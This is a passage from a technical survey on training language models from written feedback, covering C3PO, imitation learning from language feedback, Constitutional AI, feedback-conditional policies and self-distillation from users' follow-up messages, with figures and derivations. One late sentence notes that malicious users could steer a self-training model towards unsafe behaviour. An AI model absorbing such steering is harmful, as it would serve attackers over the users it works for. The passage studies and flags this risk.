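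This target favours labels. It contains at most one bit, so even a perfect explanation could add only the part of that bit the label doesn't already provide. Each annotator's label is also one of the votes that make up the majority. If three annotators all tossed coins, each label would still match the majority 75% of the time and carry 0.19 bit of information about it, but no information about the answers.

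Data preparation increases the label's advantage. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the three annotations of each pair that agree most with each other. Because the label comes first, a written reason gets no credit for stating which answer is better, although it usually does. A logistic regression can extract everything from a single yes-or-no value but may miss much of what a sentence means, so using the same classifier for every signal may not keep the comparison fair, despite the survey's argument that it does.

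The written reasons do much better at predicting how strong a preference is. Once the classifier has the label, they provide an estimated 0.892 bit about the size of the score, which can be 1, 2 or 3. Shuffling the reasons among annotators gives −0.004 bit. (The estimate can fall below zero because a classifier can do worse on new data than a guess based on overall frequencies.)

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the 0.892 bit partly measures how well an embedding preserves the word "slightly" or "much". The guidelines that Wang and colleagues reproduce required annotators to begin each reason by saying that one answer is "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. In an example published by NVIDIA, annotators who gave scores of −1, −3 and −2 began their reasons this way.

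The survey also tests whether comments point towards the better answer, using separate comments that annotators had written on each answer. It subtracts the embedding of the rejected answer's comment from that of the preferred answer's comment, does the same for the answers themselves, and measures the cosine of the angle between the two differences. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average cosine was 0.070 (about 86 degrees), compared with 0.000 after shuffling.

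But this number does not depend on which answer the annotator preferred, because reversing a preference changes the sign of both differences and leaves the cosine the same. The measure shows that comments slightly resemble the answers they describe, but they would even if they merely repeated some of the answers' words, so it does not show that comments indicate how to improve an answer.

Wang and colleagues found words associated with correctness in 49% of annotators' written reasons, with coherence in 50% and with length or detail in 31%. Those words often show which quality the annotator had in mind, information that the preference labels leave out. A learner trained to predict the majority's choice is not rewarded for identifying that quality.

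### What "make it shorter" leaves open

Comments can also be ambiguous. Suppose the evaluator reads Summary A, which has 41 words, and writes "Make it shorter." Summaries B and C, with 17 and 18 words, both satisfy the request, but B omits the woman's reason for leaving and C keeps it. The comment does not determine which is the better revision, whereas a single label preferring C to B would. The comment also does not specify how short the summary should be, or whether the request covers this post, all summaries or everything the model writes.

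In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied how models apply a comment too widely. They collected 100 pieces of feedback that applied only to some prompts, such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to the user's boss. They wrote half and had GPT-4 write the rest. When they put the feedback in the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter model and told it to follow the feedback only where relevant, its answers to irrelevant prompts changed too.

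Their remedy, called C3PO, trains the model on examples of where a comment does and does not apply. For a request to answer Python coding questions with code alone, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts to which the comment might apply, and writes prompts in each category. One asks for a basic queue class in Python.
2. GPT-4 also writes prompts that look similar but fall outside the request, such as a question about good C++ libraries for trees. Unrelated prompts, such as one about the Haitian revolution, come from an existing dataset.
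3. The model answers all the prompts without seeing the comment. Where the comment applies, the model then revises its answer to follow it.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers where the comment applies, and to reproduce its original answers everywhere else.

The loss combines these two aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{relevant}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar})$$

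The first term is the Direct Preference Optimization loss on pairs of revised and original answers. The other two are supervised finetuning losses on the original answers, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly these losses keep the model's answers close to the originals. C3PO thus turns one comment into many preference pairs and into examples of when the model should ignore the comment.

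Stephan and colleagues scored each new model from −1 to 1 on how much better it followed the feedback than the original model did. On prompts outside the feedback's scope, they measured the size of the change in either direction, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Improvement where the comment applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Supervised finetuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
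| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO kept most of the benefit of putting the comment in the prompt and removed about 70% of the unwanted change. But GPT-4 decided where each comment applied, and the test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts. The results therefore show that the model learned GPT-4's interpretation of the comment, which may differ from what the person meant. Unlike the emoji and Python requests, "Make it shorter" doesn't specify where it applies, so GPT-4 would have to guess.

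More recent work suggests that such guesses often matter. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted critical feedback from real conversations with chatbots. In the kind of case they describe, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. That comment is a good reason to change this user's recipe, but not to make every pasta recipe vegan. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A person checked 165 of these judgments and agreed with 86.1%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded the feedback that the model did not judge to apply to everyone from their experiments, although they note that it could be useful for personalising answers.

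### Informative about what?

Whether a comment is more informative than a label depends on the learner's objective, as the survey also concludes. A learner needs little beyond labels to predict which answer most annotators prefer. A comment may save it thousands of attempts at finding the wrong step in a solution, but the learner probably needs comparisons to learn how much detail people will give up for brevity.

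How much a comment tells the learner also depends on what the learner can work out alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into 2,000 answers and asked two models to revise them, with and without feedback on the error. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. The comments helped Qwen3-8B more because it was worse at finding the errors, though it still left more than a fifth of them unfixed.

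Feedback from real conversations helped too. The share of complaints that the revisions resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less certain, because the automatic judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model choose between the two revisions of each answer. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge should have chosen it every time. For the inserted errors, it did so in 80.9% of cases with the smaller model's revisions but only 54.6% with the larger model's. For the real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. A developer who used this judge's preferences to decide whether the comments had helped would have missed many of the corrections.

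## How can a model learn from answers rewritten to fit a critique?

A model can learn from answers revised to fit critiques by being finetuned on them. Revising an answer does not change the model's parameters, so without finetuning it will probably make the same mistake on the next prompt. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues call this method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). They used 5,000 critiques by hired annotators, building on their 2022 experiment with 100 critiques.

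### One round of the method

1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. A refinement model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and writes several refinements (five in the experiment on summaries).
4. A selector scores how well each refinement follows the critique and keeps the best one.
5. Developers finetune the policy to produce that refinement from the prompt alone.

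The finetuned policy then writes new answers, and the cycle can start again.

In the experiment, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 wrote the first summaries and the refinements, and also served as the selector. Its input as selector was the post, the first summary, the critique, a refinement and a question such as "Does this new summary incorporate the feedback provided?" The refinement's score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", averaged over five wordings of the question. Step 5 trained the original GPT-3 because OpenAI did not let customers finetune the instruction-following version.

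Suppose that the policy has written Summary B from the earlier example: "Quit my job after six years with nothing lined up. How do I explain it in interviews?" The annotator comments, "B leaves out why she quit." The refinement model might then write these three versions, with invented scores:

| Refinement | Selector's score |
|---|---|
| "Quit my job after six years because my employer put me on permanent nights. How do I explain it in interviews?" | 0.9 |
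| "Quit my job after six years over a dispute with my employer, with nothing lined up. How do I explain it in interviews?" | 0.4 |
| "I quit after six years and have nothing lined up. What should I tell interviewers?" | 0.1 |

The selector picks the first version, and the policy trains on the post paired with that text. The training example includes neither Summary B nor the critique, so the policy has to learn from many such examples that summaries should give reasons. The chosen version also omits that the woman has nothing lined up, but this doesn't count against it because the selector checks only whether the refinement follows the critique.

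### From a target distribution to ordinary finetuning

Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF from a description of the ideal policy. If $R(x_1 \mid c)$ measures the quality of answer $x_1$ to prompt $c$, the policy should match the target distribution

$$p^*_c(x_1) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(x_1 \mid c)\big)$$

When $\beta$ is zero, every possible text is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the best answers take more and more of the probability. Training should minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from this target to the policy $\pi_\theta$, averaged over prompts. Only part of that divergence depends on the policy, and it is the cross-entropy loss

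$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\sum_{x_1} p^*_c(x_1)\,\log \pi_\theta(x_1 \mid c)$$

This is the loss for supervised finetuning on answers drawn from the target. But nobody can draw from the target directly, since that would require a score for every possible text. Importance sampling avoids the problem by drawing $N$ answers from another distribution $q_c$, called the proposal, and weighting them to correct for the difference:

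$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i \log \pi_\theta(x_1^i \mid c), \qquad \omega_i \propto \frac{p^*_c(x_1^i)}{q_c(x_1^i)}$$

If the proposal produces one answer twice as often as another and the target rates them equally, the more frequent answer gets half the weight. The method works best when the proposal is already close to the target, and this is where critiques come in. ILF's proposal is the whole process of writing an answer $x_0$, getting a critique $f$ and refining the answer with a refinement model $\pi_\psi$:

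$$q_c(x_1) = \sum_{x_0,\,f} \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid c, x_0, f)\; p(f \mid c, x_0)\; \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$$

In this theory, a critique makes it more likely that a small sample will contain a good answer.

Scheurer and colleagues then simplify. They cannot compute $q_c$, because it sums over every first answer and every critique that a person might write, so they treat it as constant. They replace the unknown quality $R(x_1 \mid c)$ with the selector's score. Finally, they let $\beta$ go to infinity, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring refinement $x_1^*$ and leaves an ordinary finetuning loss:

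$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid c)$$

The assumption that the proposal $q_c$ is constant is the hardest step to defend. Scheurer and colleagues justify it by arguing that good human feedback makes all the refinements equally good. But $q_c$ is the probability of producing an exact text, and equally good texts can have very different probabilities. If each word has probability 0.5 in one 30-word summary and 0.4 in another, the first summary is about 800 times as likely. And if all the refinements were equally good, there would be no reason to select among them. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, assumes only that the proposal is "relatively constant".

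The next table gives the weights of the three refinements above, in order, with and without this assumption.

| $\beta$ | All equally probable under $q_c$ | First one 800 times as probable as the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.30, 0.22 | 0.00, 0.57, 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.15, 0.81, 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

At moderate values of $\beta$, the assumption changes which refinement the policy mostly learns from. At very high values, the final algorithm chooses the refinement with the highest score whatever the proposal probabilities are, so it does not really depend on the assumption. Scheurer and colleagues say ILF has an advantage over reinforcement learning because it aims at a diverse set of good answers, but in the limit of infinite $\beta$, the target contains only the answers with the highest score. The best of five refinements may also be far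 from the best possible answer.

An appendix to the 2023 paper gives a second derivation, based on Bayesian inference, which fits the algorithm better. In this derivation, the policy learns to imitate the refinement process itself, reweighted towards high scores, so the weights don't need to be divided by $q_c$. This implies that the policy also learns the refinement model's tendencies.

### Does the critique do the work?

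A refinement might be better because of the critique or simply because the model had a second try. Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether models could follow a critique. They generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told GPT-3 models to remove one, two or three of them and leave the rest unchanged. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and under 2% for the two smallest. Even the largest models usually failed this strict test, but only they had any real success, so the team used them for the summaries.

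Evaluators compared several kinds of rewritten summary with the initial summary and judged whether each version addressed the most important point in the critique. The standard errors are about two percentage points.

| Version | Preferred to the first summary | Deals with the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with a critique, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
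| Refinement with a critique, picked by the selector | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Summary written from scratch by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

About half of the improvement over the first summary came from asking the model to try again without a critique. Adding the critique raised the win rate by 4.5 percentage points, which is modest given the standard errors. Selection added another 5.2 points, but the selector had also read the critique, and the experiment did not test selection among refinements written without one. The critique had a much clearer effect on content. Refinements written with it addressed its main point 19 percentage points more often, so the model was using what the annotator wrote.

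The selector seems to have missed many good refinements. If each of five refinements independently had a 49.6% chance of addressing the critique's main point, at least one would do so 97% of the time, but the chosen refinement did so only 57.4% of the time. Either the failures cluster on certain critiques, or the selector often picks the wrong refinement. Direct tests suggest the selector was weak. Evaluators preferred its choice to a random refinement 56.0% of the time, and preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65.0% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues still recommended using the language model as the selector, treating length as a rule specific to this task. In their data, 77% of critiques concerned missing information, which a longer summary is more likely to include.

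The critique mattered more in the 2022 experiment. Refinements written without a critique were no better than the first summaries, with a win rate of 50.3%, while those written with one reached 60.5%. After selection, 72.0% of the refinements written with a critique addressed at least one of its points, compared with 15.0% of those written without it. Scheurer and colleagues wrote the critiques themselves and often described what the new summary should contain.

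### What finetuning on refinements gained

After finetuning on 5,000 refinements, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Finetuning on the summaries before refinement gave 27.3%, and finetuning on human-written summaries gave 28.9%. The instruction-following model scored 22.5% without further training. Scheurer and colleagues were surprised that refinements worked better than human-written summaries, which were of higher quality. They suggest that the model could imitate the refinements more closely, since its loss on them was lower.

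The advantage over human-written summaries is uncertain, however. The gap of 2.4 points is small relative to the standard errors of 1.7 on each figure, and in a second evaluation the two methods scored 36.0% and 35.4%. Refinements therefore seem to have been about as useful as human-written summaries. With 100 refinements, ILF did no better than finetuning on the first summaries. Using a reward model trained on preference labels to pick the best of 64 summaries beat all these finetuned models.

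Keeping the critique in the training data did not help. Scheurer and colleagues trained another model to read a first summary, write a critique and then write the refinement. Its win rate was 26.1% in the second evaluation, ten percentage points below ordinary ILF. They attribute the lower win rate to the difficulty of generating both texts, and think more data or better settings might improve it.

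Repeating the cycle gave mixed results. The team ran three rounds with 100 critiques each, finetuning the same model after each round. Evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a model finetuned once on 300 first-round refinements only 50.9% of the time. When the team instead finetuned GPT-3 from scratch on the pooled refinements from all three rounds, the figure rose to 55.6%, although the same approach with two rounds gave 48.9%. The model finetuned round by round may have done worse than the pooled one because it forgot what it had learned earlier.

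### Programs and unit tests

ILF suits programming because a computer can check the refinements. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer et al., 2023) used 974 beginner-level Python exercises, each with three unit tests, which run the program on a given input and check the output. These tests replaced the language model in selecting refinements. They also identified the programs that needed a critique, so annotators did not spend time on correct ones.

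The policy was CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. In one exercise, it had to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but its program added up the three lowest numbers overall. The critique described this error and the fix, which was to ignore negative numbers and zero. The corrected program removes those numbers before adding.

CodeGen-Mono failed all 30 attempts at about a third of the exercises. For these, annotators picked a failed program that looked easy to fix, wrote a critique and corrected the program themselves. Chen and colleagues used 44 of these corrections to train a second copy of CodeGen-Mono as the refinement model, then gave it critiques for 128 other exercises. It produced at least one working program for 78 of them within 30 attempts, and those 78 programs became the final model's training set. The other 50 critiques added nothing to this set,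 so it favoured mistakes that the refinement model could fix.

The team tested the results on 100 other exercises:

| Training data | Single attempts that pass | Exercises with a pass in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions from the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| Programs corrected by annotators | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements based on human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
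| Refinements based on InstructGPT's critiques | 25% | 59% |

ILF raised the pass rate by ten points with just 78 training examples, about as well as training on the annotators' own corrections did. This is encouraging because ILF is meant to replace such corrections, although its refinement model was trained on 44 of them. Training on the reference solutions, which were also correct, lowered the pass rate for single attempts. Chen and colleagues suspect that these solutions looked less like the programs CodeGen-Mono would write, whereas refinements keep much of the model's own code.

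To check whether the critiques mattered, Chen and colleagues shuffled them so that each program came with a critique of a different one. Before any training, CodeGen-Mono repaired 13.8% of programs within ten attempts when given the right critique, and 4.0% when given the wrong one. The trained refinement model reached 47%, but its success rate fell when critiques mentioned more bugs. They suggest splitting such critiques up and giving the model one correction at a time.

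Human critiques were also more useful than InstructGPT's. In samples of 50 critiques, the human ones addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. Of InstructGPT's critiques, 14% listed nothing to fix (the response to one faulty program was "Great job!") and another 8% were irrelevant, while none of the human critiques had either problem.

The last row of the table overstates the effect of these differences, because InstructGPT wrote the refinements as well as the critiques. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues kept the human critiques and changed only the refinement model. The final pass rate was 34% with GPT-3.5 and 32% with GPT-4, close to the original 36%. These results make it more likely that InstructGPT's poor critiques caused much of the drop to 25%, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also better models than InstructGPT. They also mean that developers can use an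 existing model for refinements instead of having annotators correct programs.

### Critiques written by the model itself

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, removed the human critic. Their aim was to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful answers. They wrote about ten principles in ordinary language, which they called a constitution, and started with a model trained only to be helpful. The first stage of their method works much like ILF:

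1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer.
2. It critiques its own answer according to a principle drawn at random from the constitution.
3. It revises the answer in light of the critique, then repeats the critique and revision with newly drawn principles.
4. Developers finetune a pretrained model on the final revisions.

In one example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model points out that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Its revised answer advises against it for the same reasons.

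Unlike ILF, this procedure has no selector to reject a bad revision. It also has no human annotator to point out mistakes the model would miss, so the model has only the principle and its own judgment. The approach therefore depends on the model recognising harm when told to look for it. Bai and colleagues tested this ability with 438 comparisons of two answers, and larger models were better at identifying the preferable one.

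Repeated revisions made the answers progressively less harmful, and writing a critique first worked better than revising directly. Since the same model wrote both the critique and the revision, the critique added no new information. It probably helped by making the model reason about the fault before rewriting. The finetuned model was the starting point for a second stage, in which a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on the resulting preference labels.

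### How fully do newer models act on critiques?

All of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. *Feedback Friction* tested stronger models from late 2024 and early 2025: three Llama models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The study gave them nearly ideal critiques, so that most remaining mistakes would come from failing to use the feedback.

Each model answered questions from nine tasks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge and multiplication. When an answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a full solution if one existed, and wrote a critique. A filter hid the final answer if the critique revealed it. The model then tried again, using all its previous attempts and critiques as context, for up to ten rounds.

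Detailed critiques helped far more than just saying that the answer was wrong. They raised the final accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick by 26.7 points to 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by 10.6 points to 96.5% on the science questions. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and all the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by acting on every sound critique. Even the best were 15% to 25% short on AIME, or roughly five to seven of its 30 problems, and 3% to 8% short on the science questions.

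The researchers also had another model, o4-mini, classify the mistakes that the two versions of Claude still made after ten rounds on four of the tasks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these mistakes to Claude's failure to use a clear and accurate critique, and most of the others to faulty critiques. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option after being told it was wrong. Generating 25 answers and discarding those that repeated an earlier mistake improved accuracy, but not enough to close the gap.

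A failed refinement matters less in ILF than it would to a user, because the selector can discard it and keep a better one. The critique is wasted only if every refinement fails. Developers can also generate more refinements, which costs far less than collecting more critiques.

The size of these gaps in current models is less clear, since the models in the study are now several generations old. In the 2026 experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash fixed nearly all the inserted errors with feedback, but it could already fix most of them without any. *Feedback Friction* measured whether a critique can help a model solve a problem it has just failed to solve alone, which is a harder task.

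## How can a critique change the model's word choices directly?

Finetuning on a selected refinement uses the critique only to produce a better text. The model then learns to imitate all of that text, including words that had nothing to do with the critique, and gets no information about which words in its first answer were at fault. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead use the feedback in the training step. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Adding the feedback to the prompt shifts those probabilities, and the shift shows which of the model's choices the feedback would have changed.

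### Learning which answers earn which comments

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model to predict an answer from the prompt and the feedback that answer received. Each training example puts the feedback, which usually follows the answer, before the prompt. They call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy. A user can then put praise before a new prompt, and the model should write an answer that would earn that praise.

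Bayes' rule gives the distribution that the model is learning. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p(c \mid x,y)$ the probability that the evaluator responds with comment $c$. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the woman's reason for leaving her job in 10% of its summaries. The evaluator writes "Clear and complete" about 80% of the summaries that give the reason and 10% of those that don't. Of the summaries with that comment, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, give the reason. A model that has learned this distribution will include the reason 47% of the time when the prompt asks for a clear and complete summary.

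Training uses the ordinary supervised finetuning loss. Bad answers are useful too, because a bad answer paired with its criticism is a correct example of the kind of answer that draws such criticism. Nobody has to turn the comments into numbers. Luo and colleagues point out that a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both get a reward of 0.8, although they need different corrections.

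A second, online stage improves the policy with its own answers:

1. The model receives a prompt preceded by a positive comment and writes an answer.
2. The critic writes a new comment on that answer.
3. The model trains to produce the answer given the new comment, which may differ from the one it was aiming for.

In the example, 47% of summaries give the reason at the start of the second round, and applying Bayes' rule again raises the share to 88%. Each round increases whatever earns the requested comment, sometimes too much. When the requested comments praised conciseness, the answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues removed comments about length.

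They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, using comments from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They compared it mainly with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-5-nano also supplied the scores for GRPO.

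| Training | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Finetuning on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Finetuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method roughly ties with the best score-based method on each set. Comments can evidently replace scores here, but the table shows little evidence that their extra detail helped. The method also still used some scores and answer checking, since GPT-5-nano's scores determined which comments counted as positive and the first stage used one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem.

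The model learned to respond to the content of the comments. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it got 68.5% right when the prompt began with praise and 17.1% when it began with harsh criticism. The untrained model got 63.8%. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74% of the answers contained code, compared with 23% after praise. In a smaller version of the experiment, comments in the style of an ordinary user worked less well than those in the style of a professional reviewer, averaging 32.8% against 35.3%.

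### Scoring each token with the user's next message

A feedback-conditional policy still needs a positive comment in the prompt after training. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) change how the model answers ordinary prompts, using the user's next message as feedback. They use self-distillation, which takes the predictions a model makes when shown some extra text and trains the model to make them without that text.

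Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO answer to the question of whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method then runs the same model over its answer twice, once with the original prompt $x$ and once with the user's message $o$ added to it. The added text tells the model that this is a future message from the user and that it should guide the answer. For each token $y_i$, given the tokens $y_{<i}$ before it, the advantage is

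$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

A token's advantage is positive when the message makes the token more likely. Training reinforces tokens with a positive advantage and makes tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability without the message | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
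| , (comma) | 0.70 | 0.02 | −3.56 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The complaint is about the whole sentence after "YES", but the model's mistake was writing a comma instead of stopping. A preference label or a scalar reward would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

The formula follows from asking the model to match its own better-informed predictions. At one position in the answer, let $p$ be the model's distribution over next tokens without the message and $q$ its distribution with the message, which training treats as fixed. The gradient of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

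$$\nabla\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v \nabla p(v)\, \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + \sum_v \nabla p(v) = -\sum_v p(v)\, \nabla \log p(v)\, \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The second sum vanishes because probabilities always add up to one. The last logarithm is the advantage of token $v$, so reducing the divergence makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

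In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues computed the advantage only for the tokens that appeared in the answer. This takes less computation, but Song and Zheng (2026) describe a drawback in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. Penalising a token doesn't identify a good replacement, and mostly raises the probability of alternatives that were already likely. That is enough if the model was already fairly likely to stop after "YES", but it would do little for a correction that the model was very unlikely to produce.

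In a feedback-conditional policy, the comment in the prompt describes the answer to come, so a complaint produces a bad answer. Here the prompt presents the complaint as guidance, so the model avoids the fault if it interprets the message that way.

### What real conversations taught the model

The main experiment used 14,000 conversations between people and chatbots, with about 50,000 follow-up messages. The conversations came from a collection that makes up about 3% of a much larger dataset and was selected for signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for a revision. As a check, the team also trained on a random sample of the same size from the larger dataset. The table shows two of the four models they tested.

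| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | After selected conversations | After random conversations | Qwen3-4B | After selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
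| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved a little on every benchmark. Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval but got worse on the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models get a weaker or less stable signal because they are less able to interpret the follow-up messages. Two versions of Olmo3-7B mostly improved by a point or less.

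Ordinary finetuning on the chatbots' answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written them, and the users were dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations.

Many user messages are not feedback. In one example, the user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked what 27 times 4 is. The arithmetic question hardly changed the model's predictions for the email, so the advantages were close to zero. This probably explains why training on random conversations did little harm.

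Even relevant messages can train the model to behave wrongly, because the method doesn't determine how widely a message applies. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' pasta example, the method would make the model more likely to suggest vegan recipes to everyone. Their estimates suggest that such cases are common.

The same property is useful when a model serves one person. In a simulation, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who liked them concise, casual and easy for beginners. Its win rate against the untrained model passed 85% after 50 interactions and 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, so real users may be harder to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer such a model towards unsafe behaviour, since the method can't distinguish well-meant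 messages from malicious ones.

### Learning from second attempts

A follow-up message doesn't establish whether an answer was right. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines critiques with a reward for each answer, given by a program or a language model judge. The learner makes a group of first attempts at a problem, a critic comments on each, and the learner then makes a second attempt after seeing the critique.

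Ordinary reinforcement learning on these exchanges teaches the model to use critiques but does little for its first attempts. That is a problem because users want a good answer the first time and usually won't supply a critique. The first of two remedies trains the model to produce its second attempts from the original prompt $x_0$ alone. For second attempts $y_1^1, \dots, y_1^N$ with rewards $r_1^1, \dots, r_1^N$, the update is

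$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(r_1^i - b\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1^i \mid x_0)$$

A second attempt becomes more likely if it scores above the baseline $b$ and less likely if it scores below. Imitating selected refinements, by contrast, only reinforces good answers.

The usual choice for $b$, as in GRPO, is the average reward of the second attempts. This can erase the signal. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and each second attempt is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. If all $N$ are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the update is zero. This happens with probability

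$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, the probability that all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail is $0.95^8 + 0.05^8$, or about 66%. In about two thirds of the groups, the model would learn nothing from eight correct solutions, even if it could rarely find one at the first attempt. Better critiques would make such groups more common.

Song and colleagues instead set $b$ to the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts are correct, $b$ is 0.25, so a correct second attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. A correct second attempt therefore produces an update unless all the first attempts are also correct.

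They also leave out a correction. The model wrote its second attempts with a critique in the prompt, so an unbiased update would weight each attempt by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio becomes extreme over a long answer. If every token in a 100-token answer is 0.9 times as likely without the critique, the ratio is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Training was still unstable when they limited the ratio to a fixed range, and dropping the ratio worked better. Scheurer and colleagues made a similar simplification for imitation learning by treating the probability of producing each refinement as constant.

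### Predicting the critique

The second remedy trains the model to predict the critic's words about its attempt, alongside reinforcement learning. The combined objective is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward over both attempts, $c$ is the critique of attempt $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of prediction. This revives Weston's forward prediction from 2016.

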